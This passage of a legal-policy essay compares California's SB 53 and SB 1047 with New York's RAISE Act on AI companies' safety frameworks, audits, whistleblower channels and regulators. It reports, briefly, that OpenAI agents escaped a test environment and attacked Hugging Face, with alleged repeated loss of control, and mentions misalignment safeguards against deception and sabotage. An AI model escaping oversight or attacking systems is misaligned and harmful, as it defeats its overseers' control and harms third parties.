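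If the company's transparency report falsely states that the committee approved the model, the company commits a second violation, and its maximum penalty in California rises to $2 million. In New York, the penalty for the second violation could be up to $3 million if a court treats it as "subsequent" to the first, a term the act does not define. Leaving the committee out of the report is safer, but a report that describes the approval process as complete might still mislead a reader who knows the framework.

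The company would face the penalty, not the chief executive. The release would also have violated SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, although under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have sought an injunction but not the main penalty.

If the sentence instead read "The safety committee may be consulted before release," and the model, the tests and the committee stayed the same, the chief executive could release the model on Tuesday without asking anyone. She would have done nothing the framework prohibits, so neither state could penalize the company for failing to comply with it.

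New York's requirement of detail would not prevent this, because the company could add that the chief executive decides alone. The Tuesday release would then be lawful, though the company might still break the rule on misleading statements if it kept telling journalists that the committee "oversees" releases.

There are useful versions between these two. With "must be consulted", the chief executive can ignore the committee's advice but has to ask for it, and the committee's answer will presumably be on record. With "will approve, unless the chief executive decides otherwise in writing", she has to sign a written exception to overrule the committee. A company gives up very little power by adopting either rule, but the Tuesday release would breach either one.

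### Why a company might promise less

Each "must" in a framework creates a possible violation, so a cautious lawyer will advise changing it to "may" wherever the law allows. California's law often allows it, because it requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" a subject. A company that follows a strict framework 95% of the time can owe a penalty, while a company with hardly any rules owes nothing. SB 1047's standard of reasonable care would have partly offset this, but neither of the newer laws has such a standard.

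It is harder to say how strong this incentive to write vaguely is in practice. A maximum penalty of $1 million gives companies only a weak reason to follow their rules or to avoid writing them. The cost of defending a lawsuit and the embarrassment of being the first company to lose one probably matter more. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks a month before SB 53 took effect, when companies did not yet face any penalty, and found them already vague. Comparing those frameworks with later versions might show whether the penalties have made them vaguer.

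Companies also have reasons to promise more. A framework with no firm rules might not comply with the law, particularly in New York, and failing to publish a compliant framework carries the same maximum penalty as breaking one. Business customers and prospective employees can also read the framework.

A company's freedom to amend its framework probably weakens its duty to comply more than vague wording does. If the framework lets her amend it, a chief executive who expects the committee to vote against a release can probably avoid a breach by changing "must approve" to "may be consulted" before the vote and publishing the change after the release.

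So a company with good lawyers should rarely need to break its framework on purpose. The penalty will mostly fall on companies that forget a rule or are in too much of a hurry to change it first. It is still useful, because hurry is a common reason for skipping safety checks. Companies also have a reason to avoid a public amendment, since they must explain in writing why they removed a safeguard just before a launch.

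### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

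In the system card, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and applied the label as a precaution.

According to the Midas Project, the High label also required safeguards against misalignment, which are measures to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that the model needed these safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had tested GPT-5.3-Codex for this ability and concluded that the model lacked it, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

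OpenAI also conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and told Nolan that it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

If Calvin is right about the wording, OpenAI broke its framework regardless of how much autonomy the model had. If OpenAI is right, the case depends on the autonomy tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies only on proxies, which are tests of related abilities. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings of how well models complete tasks on their own. As a precaution, OpenAI assumed that the model might have reached the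 High level in cybersecurity, but it did not make the same assumption about long-range autonomy.

The ambiguity could help either side in court. A judge might decline to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule, but OpenAI wrote the rule, and it would be odd if a company could avoid penalties by drafting its rules badly. The good-faith defense would not settle the matter, because it protects statements and the main accusation is about conduct.

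OpenAI had to follow SB 53's publication rule for amendments if the system card materially changed the framework's meaning, but it had no need to amend anything if the card only explained what the framework had always meant.

OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance with SB 53. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He sees little excuse for a company to break a plan that it can choose itself and change when necessary.

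A similar complaint would be harder to bring now that OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. A critic who relies on a passage in the Preparedness Framework must first show that the passage is still legally binding.

The dispute over these safeguards resumed in July, just after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026).

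### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The July escape led to a lawsuit that did not center on SB 53. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) refers to the industry's compliance with "California laws" but does not name SB 53.

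California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

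OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California is seeking only $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if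 the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who relied on one, as a violation.

But the older laws offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The facts also fit the older laws better. SB 53 has no general ban on careless testing. Bonta could win a penalty for the way OpenAI ran its tests only by showing that the company broke a commitment in its framework, and that framework covers the risk of models evading oversight during in-house use only "in some cases". The claim about public assurances fits SB 53 better, because the law prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But the state would still have to connect the assurances to catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, and overcome the good-faith defense.

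The state could still try to use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. Bonta's main accusation, however, is that the attack resulted from "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety. A company with such a culture could still keep every promise in its framework if the framework promised very little.

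## Auditors, state offices and employees as checks

California and New York can penalize a company for ignoring its own framework, but only if someone notices. A company might promise in its framework that a five-member safety committee reviews every frontier model before release. If the committee stopped meeting in March and its chair signed the approval forms alone from then on, outsiders would have no reason to suspect it, because the published framework would not change and the models might still be perfectly safe.

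An auditor could discover this by asking for the committee's minutes, as could a state official with the power to demand records, and an employee might already know it. SB 1047 provided for all three checks, whereas SB 53 relies mostly on employees and the amended RAISE Act mostly on a new state office.

### The yearly audit in SB 1047

From January 1, 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have checked compliance with all of section 22603, which contained the protocol, the testing duties and the ban on dangerous releases. The developer would have had to give the auditor unredacted material when needed.

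The California Legislature listed what the auditor's report had to contain:

1. a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
2. any violations the auditor had identified, and any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes;
3. an evaluation of how well the developer's internal controls worked, covering the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff in charge of compliance;
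4. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Internal controls, a term from financial auditing, are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff do what they are supposed to. In the example, the auditor would have asked for the minutes, found none after March and reported a violation, because the company had not implemented its protocol as written.

The word "empowerment" meant that the auditor would also have had to examine how much power the designated person really had. The company would have had to publish the report, redacting only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted version. None of the other three texts requires an outsider to examine whether a governance post has any real authority.

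The audit had weak points. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, and although the bill called for an "independent audit", section 22603 did not define independence or expressly stop a firm from auditing a developer it also advised. The Government Operations Agency, a California state agency, was supposed to issue regulations for auditors, which might have dealt with this. A yearly audit is also slow, so a committee that stopped meeting in March might have gone unnoticed until the following January. (The clause on penalties for auditors seems to contain a drafting slip. It singles out the paragraph on publishing the report, which is the developer's job, when the drafters presumably meant the next paragraph, which bars auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything material.)

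### Whether the original RAISE Act required audits

Summaries of the original RAISE Act disagree about audits. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, written while the bill was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, lists third-party audits among the duties of large AI companies. That version of the bill did not require them, though earlier drafts did.

The New York State Senate's *S. 6953* (2025), which Senator Gounardes introduced on March 27, 2025, would have required a yearly audit in wording close to SB 1047's. As in SB 1047, the auditor had to assess the "designation and empowerment" of senior personnel. The New York State Legislature's amended print, S6953-A, kept the audit. Hochul signed the next print, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* (2025), which has no audit clause.

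The original RAISE Act did not require audits, and the amended act doesn't either. The signed text may have added to the confusion by requiring a developer to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, but the developer did not have to let any third party do so.

### The audits that SB 53 lost and Illinois adopted

The California Assembly's privacy committee added an audit requirement to SB 53 on July 16, 2025, and legislators removed it within two months. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that companies would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them." An audit suits a law of this kind because somebody has to check whether companies follow their protocols.

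The audits would not have started until 2030. The delay was meant to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing. New York's drafts had allowed far less time, with the audit duty beginning when the act took effect or 90 days after a developer first counted as large, whichever was later.

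The bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describe a narrower audit than SB 1047's. The auditor would have assessed whether a company had "substantially complied" with its own protocol and reported any substantial noncompliance during the previous year. Such an audit would probably have exposed a committee that had stopped meeting, if the auditor considered the lapse substantial. But the auditor would not have had to examine how much power anyone had. If a protocol gave the head of safety only an advisory role, and the company followed it, the auditor would have had no noncompliance to report on that point.

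The public would also have learned less. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing the audit, but the draft exempted that summary from public records requests.

The Assembly amended the bill on September 2 and September 5, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the CalMatters summaries suggest that it removed the audit requirement in the first round. A second *SB 53* analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), for a September 11 hearing, lists the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

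The final law also requires less disclosure about outside checks than the July 8 draft did. The draft required a company releasing a model to disclose how much access outside assessors had received beforehand, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their freedom to speak about their findings. If the release would pose a catastrophic risk, the company also had to explain how it decided to go ahead. The final law requires the company to summarize only "the extent to which" third-party evaluators were involved. That summary may not reveal how long a testing firm had to do its work or whether it had signed a confidentiality agreement.

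Illinois does require independent audits of safety compliance, under SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and otherwise has requirements similar to California's, according to The Paypers. The Paypers doesn't give a separate date for the first audits, which may start later than the law itself, as SB 53's would have by four years. An Illinois audit could be useful to other states if the auditor looks at governance, because a company will normally have one release process for the whole country.

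### The anonymous channel for employees in California

California still prescribes one internal structure. A large developer must have a "reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can report dangers and violations to the company anonymously. Under section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, the process works as follows:

1. An employee makes a report, believing in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.
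2. At least once a month, the company tells the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares such reports with its officers and directors.

The company has to send the monthly update to somebody whose name it doesn't know, so it needs some kind of two-way system.

In the example, a risk analyst could report that the safety committee has not met since March. Her report would qualify because the company would have violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework. The report would reach the directors within about three months, even if the committee's chair did not want it to. The company does not have to accept her account, and it could truthfully tell her every month that it has taken no action. But the directors could no longer claim ignorance, because they would have been told about the problem, which item 9 of the framework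 does not guarantee.

The channel's main weakness is that few people can use it. It is open to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The risk analyst presumably qualifies, but the assistant who used to book the committee's meeting room and the product manager who receives the forms with one signature instead of five do not. Both of them may know more about the lapse than the analyst does.

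SB 1047's channel had the same monthly updates and quarterly reports but was wider in other respects:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could or can use it | All employees, including corporate officers; employees of contractors and subcontractors working on covered models; unpaid advisers who dealt with the risk of critical harm | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
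| What they could or can report | Violations of section 22603 or any other law; false or misleading statements about the protocol; failure to tell employees about known risks | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 |

The assistant and the product manager could both have used SB 1047's channel. So could an engineer at an outside testing firm who saw the company ignore her results, if she worked on a covered model. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also protected people at outside firms that help assess catastrophic risk, but according to the September analysis, changes to the bill removed contractors.

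### Reporting to the government

An employee who doesn't trust the internal channel can go outside the company. Under SB 53, frontier developers of any size may not stop covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee needs "reasonable cause" to believe the information shows a danger or a violation, a stricter test than the good faith required for the internal channel. She can sue over retaliation and recover her attorney's fees if she wins.

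Companies must also tell staff about these rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes workplace notices and a yearly written notice that employees must acknowledge.

Employees who are not "covered" can still rely on an older California law that protects people who report legal violations. SB 53 makes a breach of the framework a violation, so the older law would probably protect the assistant if she told the Attorney General that the committee never meets.

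Her protection depends on how the company wrote its framework. If the framework stated that the committee "may" review each model, the company would not have broken it by skipping the reviews, so she would have a much weaker claim to be reporting a violation. Vague wording therefore leaves the Attorney General with less to penalize and most employees with less that they can safely report. SB 1047 would have avoided this problem by also protecting employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm when their employer had broken no law.

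New York has no equivalent to California's channel. The first two prints of the RAISE bill barred companies from punishing employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who told the developer or the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. But neither print required an anonymous channel, monthly updates or reports to directors. S6953-B dropped the section on employees along with the audit requirement, and the amended act, printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, did not restore that section.

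The act does not limit existing rights, so New Yorkers keep any protection they have under other laws. Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state. However, the act defines such an incident mainly by deaths, injuries or a model that deceives its developer, so a committee that has stopped meeting does not qualify.

### What New York's new office can demand

New York has instead created a regulator within the Department of Financial Services to carry out the RAISE Act. It is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, according to the National Law Review. Large developers register with it through the state's online portal.

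Besides its contacts, a company must give DIGIT its trading names, addresses and the identity of its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. They also share the cost of running the office.

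This list shows the state who might be able to replace a company's board, but it doesn't cover the board itself, the executives or any safety committee. A private developer presumably has to update its statement if somebody buys 6% of the company, but it doesn't have to if it abolishes its safety committee, unless DIGIT asks for that information in its form.

The Paypers reports that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university, will work with DIGIT to review the safety frameworks that companies submit. The center, which has $55 million in donations and capital according to the same report, will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently.

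The amended act requires companies to publish their frameworks but not to submit them, though DIGIT may consider a rule requiring them to do so. Even without such a rule, the reviewers can read the public versions, with whatever redactions the companies have made.

These reviews could be useful for judging whether a framework describes governance "in detail", as New York requires, but they are less suited to checking whether the description is true. The RAISE Act does not mention the center, and it gives neither the center nor DIGIT an express power to inspect a company's offices, question its staff or demand minutes. A reviewer might therefore praise the five-member committee based only on a written description of it.

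DIGIT could learn more about what companies actually do through its power to consider further reporting requirements. It might, for example, require each large developer to report every year how many models its safety committee reviewed, how often the committee objected and how often it was overruled. The rule would not require companies to have a committee, but if a company's framework promised one and it had not met, the company would have to admit this or make a false statement about its compliance, which the act penalizes. DIGIT seems to have fairly good authority for such a rule because the act refers to information that would "facilitate safety and transparency", although a company could argue that the act's examples mostly concern incidents and documents.

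The Attorney General, not DIGIT, is responsible for suing companies that break their frameworks. On November 17, 2026, a day after California sued OpenAI, New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as the National Law Review reports. DIGIT must consider passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General. The new unit should make follow-up on a good lead more likely, but neither the reports nor the summaries are likely to reveal that a committee has stopped meeting.

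### California's Office of Emergency Services

California gave the equivalent filings to its Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Its role is more limited than DIGIT's:

| | New York: DIGIT | California: Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of large developers | Yes, renewed at least every two years | No |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies |
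| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | Usually 72 hours | Usually 15 days |
| Power to make rules | Broad, including possible new reporting duties | Can designate federal rules as a substitute for state incident reporting |
| Yearly report to the governor and legislature | From 2028 | From 2027 |

California's Attorney General must also report every year, from 2027, on what covered employees have disclosed. These reports will contain only anonymous, combined information, so they might show that employees at AI companies often complain about missing safety reviews, but not which companies the complaints are about.

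The internal-use summaries are the only regular filing in either state about what happens inside a company between releases. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required companies to publish these risk assessments on their websites. The September amendments replaced publication with a confidential summary that only officials with a specific need to know may read. New York has a similar restriction.

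Confidentiality lets a company be franker about weaknesses in its monitoring, because attackers and competitors won't read about them. But the company writes the summary, and neither law sets a minimum length or requires the company to say who made the assessment. A three-paragraph summary of an 80-page assessment might satisfy the duty. Neither office has an express right to ask for the full assessment.

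An official could still spot possible lapses by comparing the summaries with the company's framework. If the company promises in its framework to assess each month how staff use its most capable model, but reports no assessments in two consecutive quarterly summaries, the official has reason to ask why. This works only for promises about internal use that are specific enough to check.

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have let the Attorney General request a nearly or completely unredacted protocol at any time. The newer laws require a company to keep the unredacted text of its framework for five years, but do not expressly entitle anyone in government to see it. An Attorney General can still subpoena documents, as Bonta did in his investigation of OpenAI. But he did so after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and an investigator would have no similar reason to start if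 a committee quietly stopped meeting.

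## Why the later laws dropped required structures

SB 1047's auditor would have examined how much power the designated senior personnel had. The later laws do not even require a company to designate such people. A bargain that legislators struck in September 2025 cannot explain why a clause was already missing in July.

### When the senior-personnel clause disappeared

California's SB 1047 contained the senior-personnel clause when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The July 8, 2025 draft of SB 53 did not contain the clause, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which printed that draft with its own changes marked, did not add it. When the Assembly removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in September, the bill had already lacked a senior-personnel clause for at least two months.

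The July draft had no clause on internal governance practices either. Its safety and security protocol had to cover nine subjects, or ten after the committee's changes, and governance was not among them. Legislators must have added the clause between the July hearing and the bill's passage in September. SB 1047's duty to designate senior personnel was already gone by July, so they did not gradually soften it into a duty to describe "internal governance practices".

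With the committee's changes, the July draft would instead have required a developer releasing a new model to publish its reasons for the release and how it made the decision. If a chief executive had overruled the head of risk, an honest account of the process would probably have had to mention it. The draft also required the protocol to describe its subjects "in specific detail".

Neither requirement is in the final law. California companies must publish their standing arrangements, which reveal less than an account of a particular decision would, and the law does not specify how much detail is required. New York's negotiators recovered part of what was lost in December 2025 by including the words "in detail".

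New York's senior-personnel clause lasted longer. It was in the first version of the RAISE bill in March 2025 and in the text Governor Hochul signed that December. In between, legislators cut the audits, the employee protections and the requirement that outsiders be able to check compliance with the protocol. If companies had found the clause a serious burden, that would have been an obvious time to cut it too.

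New York dropped the clause only when it replaced the whole text with one that closely follows SB 53. It therefore seems to have lost the clause by copying California, which had already dropped its own. It is harder to explain why California did so between September 2024 and July 2025.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. It ignored how a model was used, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It also was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

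He did not mention the senior personnel, the audits or the contents of the protocol. He agreed with Senator Wiener, the bill's author, on the general need for protocols and wrote that they "must be adopted".

He came closest to criticizing the bill's duties when he complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This could support lighter duties in general, since a model that mostly drafts emails arguably needs less supervision than one that helps run a power grid. But it is a weak argument against the senior-personnel clause, because a company could have made the designation in a short memo, whatever its models did.

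Newsom signed SB 53 even though it does not resolve his first two objections. It still selects models by computing power, and it still applies regardless of how a company's customers use them. Perhaps he accepted a crude threshold because the duties were lighter, or perhaps he had vetoed the earlier bill partly for reasons he did not state. The veto explains why California needed a new bill, but Newsom's message does not explain why the new bill left out the clause.

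### The expert report's case for transparency

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report on governing AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025, after more than 60 people and organizations had commented on a draft. It did not argue for or against any particular bill, but the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented it as a framework that could help policymakers in California and elsewhere.

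The California Report on Frontier AI Policy met Newsom's demand for evidence fairly directly. It said that evidence of models helping novices with dangerous weapons had grown since its March draft, and quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Bommasani and colleagues begin their case for transparency by noting that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Companies in other industries have misused this kind of advantage. For example, ExxonMobil researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

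AI developers disclose little. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 14 major developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures to reduce them. More disclosure would let outsiders spot bad practices. It would also help a government direct its limited enforcement resources and decide whether it needs further rules.

This last benefit is probably the best reason for a state to begin with disclosure. Legislators who do not know how companies manage risk could easily require the wrong thing, and a bad requirement can be hard to remove once companies have organized around it. This argument is persuasive for safety tests, because the science of testing is immature and a test written into law in 2024 might have been useless by 2026.

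This argument is less persuasive for the senior-personnel clause, because a state does not need better science to require that somebody be in charge. Companies in older industries have long had compliance officers, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow governance practices from such industries.

Bommasani and colleagues also did not present transparency as a substitute for prescriptive rules. They cite California's building code, which limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, as an example of successful regulation. They call such standards "extremely prescriptive" but note that people still build homes every day. They conclude that technology can thrive under rules that are prescriptive "for a particular reason" and do not impair its beneficial use.

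They also warned that transparency is often insufficient without independent checks, and acknowledged that some scholars fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish more without changing anything that matters. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify": companies would disclose what they know, and outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers would help test whether the disclosures were true.

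Neither the report's five main areas for greater disclosure nor the eight key principles in its executive summary mention a senior person responsible for compliance. The five areas are data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models once people use them. A legislator drafting from these lists would have found no objection to SB 1047's named-officer clause and no recommendation to include one.

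One legal concern in the report slightly favors required structures. A duty to disclose can raise free-speech problems because it compels a company to speak, and courts are more likely to uphold it if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A statement of who approves a release should pass that test, but an explanation of why the company considers the risk acceptable might be more contentious. A duty to appoint someone avoids much of the problem because the company does not have to publish anything.

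### How SB 53 adopted the report

Wiener told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 53 drew on the report's recommendations, and the committee described the bill as an attempt to implement them. Several findings in the July draft of the bill repeat the report's key principles almost word for word.

According to the report, greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust "as part of a trust-but-verify approach". The July finding repeats this sentence but omits the quoted words. The report also lists three key instruments for increasing transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The finding lists only whistleblower protections and information sharing.

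The draft that reached the committee relied on the report's case for disclosure but left out much of its case for verification. The committee tried to restore some verification by adding yearly audits starting in 2030, and it compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams.

The committee also supported its case for audits with a mistaken claim about New York's RAISE Act, which had just passed. It wrote that the act required independent audits and called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. But it cited an earlier print, A6453-A, and New York's legislators had removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill in June.

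The committee called SB 53 a "light-touch" bill that "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. Companies had to explain "whether and how" they assessed and managed catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a company could sometimes answer that it did not. This lends limited support to the argument that "none" might be an acceptable answer about governance, because the bill did not yet include the governance clause.

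The bill's supporters also defended this approach. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, and a coalition of advocacy groups told the committee that SB 53 required openness about companies' approaches "rather than prescribe specific technical standards". That addresses the fear that the state would choose the wrong test for biological risk, but it does not explain leaving out a duty to designate a senior employee, which is not a technical standard. The committee did not object to required structures in general, since it kept the anonymous channel for employees and proposed the audits.

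The shutdown duty is the best-documented case of a requirement in SB 1047 becoming a duty to disclose. The committee amended SB 53 so that a developer had to disclose only whether it could shut down a model it controlled, and twice noted that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require developers to have this ability. The final law does not expressly require even the disclosure.

The committee's summary of SB 1047 does not mention the senior-personnel clause, although it covers the protocols, the shutdown duty, the risk assessments, the audits, the proposed state board, the penalties and the protections for employees. The committee may not have considered the clause important enough to include.

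Legislators did not follow the report on every point in SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against deciding which companies to regulate by their general size, because a small developer can build an influential and potentially dangerous model. The committee nevertheless added a revenue threshold of $100 million, which the final law raised to $500 million. Legislators could likewise have kept the clause if they had wanted it, even though the report did not mention senior personnel.

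### What companies had already promised

Leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about severe risks, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the Legislature passed SB 1047. Among other things, they promised to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks, keep these under review, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out their other commitments.

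SB 53's clause on internal governance practices covers much the same subject in vaguer terms. A company that keeps the Seoul promise has to give people particular jobs and the means to do them. Under SB 53, it has to describe how it approaches instituting "practices", which might include assigning jobs but need not. SB 1047's clause was narrower than the Seoul promise, since it concerned only compliance with the protocol, but it would have been binding and would have required the responsible people to be senior.

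Voluntary promises influenced SB 53. According to one of the July findings, developers had "already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments. The Secure AI Project and its allies told the committee that the bill required very little of large companies compared with what they were already doing. The groups argued that the companies were managing these risks themselves but had no duty to tell the public how.

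The grades from Stelling and colleagues show that few companies had published a commitment to have a named officer, so a bill based on common practice would tend to omit one. Requiring a named senior officer might have looked like a new demand, even if most companies had somebody who did the work.

Existing practice helps explain why SB 53 is modest in general, but not why the drafters chose "practices" over the more specific wording that companies had already accepted in the Seoul promise. Legislators could have made that promise binding by requiring each company to assign responsibility for its framework, which would have been quite close to the clause they left out.

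### What industry groups objected to

The senior-personnel clause does not seem to have been an important reason for opposing SB 1047. On September 6, 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, writing for itself and other associations, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. Its letter criticized many of the bill's duties but did not mention that clause.

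The chamber objected mainly to liability. It compared a model's developer to an engine designer held responsible for every car later built around the engine. It also opposed the shutdown duty and a requirement that companies renting out large computing clusters collect information about their customers. It preferred federal rules but was willing to consider an executive order or a new bill the following year, perhaps building on the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

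The table compares the objections in Newsom's message and the chamber's letter with what happened in SB 53.

| Feature of SB 1047 | Did Newsom object? | Did the chamber object? | Final version of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting models by computing power and cost | Yes | Yes | Keeps the computing threshold; uses the company's revenue instead of the model's cost |
| Applying the same rules however people use a model | Yes | Yes | Still does so |
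| Duty of reasonable care, with liability for harm | No | Yes | Omitted |
| Ability to shut a model down | No | Yes | Omitted |
| Customer checks by operators of computing clusters | No | Yes | Omitted |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Omitted, after legislators added and then removed a version |
| Designated senior personnel | No | No | Omitted |

SB 53 matches the chamber's wishes better than Newsom's, because it keeps both features that he criticized and omits the three duties that only the chamber opposed. This does not prove that the chamber's letter shaped the bill, since the chamber opposed so many of SB 1047's demanding provisions in it that almost any lighter bill would have matched fairly well. Lobbying also cannot easily explain the omission in the last row, because the chamber did not ask for it in its letter.

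Anthropic's cautious support for the amended version of SB 1047 is further evidence of this. That version still contained the senior-personnel clause, so the company evidently did not consider the clause a reason to withhold support.

Industry had a more visible influence on SB 53. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the $100 million revenue threshold, it noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in a proposal for transparency rules. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed it unless amended. That September's amendments, which included removing audits, addressed some opponents' concerns. But the bill already lacked the senior-personnel clause when that round of bargaining began.

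The most likely explanation is that Wiener built the safety provisions of SB 53 around the expert report, which did not list a responsible officer among its main proposals. Opponents who wanted a lighter bill had no reason to ask for the old clause, and supporters had audits and employee protections to defend, so perhaps nobody cared enough about the clause to propose it.

This is an inference from the order of events and from what the main participants discussed. The documents show that SB 53 took its emphasis on transparency from the report, but not that anyone considered the senior-personnel clause and rejected it. Wiener may have had a reason he did not give in his statement to the committee, such as believing that Newsom would veto any bill too similar to SB 1047.

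### Why New York took California's text

Hochul gave her reason for changing New York's bill in the memorandum she issued when she signed the original RAISE Act. She wrote that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The firm says the 2026 amendments address her concerns by bringing the act into line with California's law.

The senior-personnel clause was vague, but Hochul could have fixed it by adding a sentence requiring, for example, that the person be a corporate officer and oversee compliance with the protocol. The phrase New York adopted from California, "internal governance practices", is no more specific.

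Her complaint better fits the original act's ban on deployments that would create an "unreasonable" risk, a word the act did not define. The amended act dropped this ban, which removed a source of uncertainty but also a duty that might have stopped a dangerous release.

Hochul also wanted the two states to share a benchmark. A company that operates nationwide can then write one framework, train its staff on one set of rules and publish one report for each model. In California, Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that states work toward consistent rules to reduce the burden on developers.

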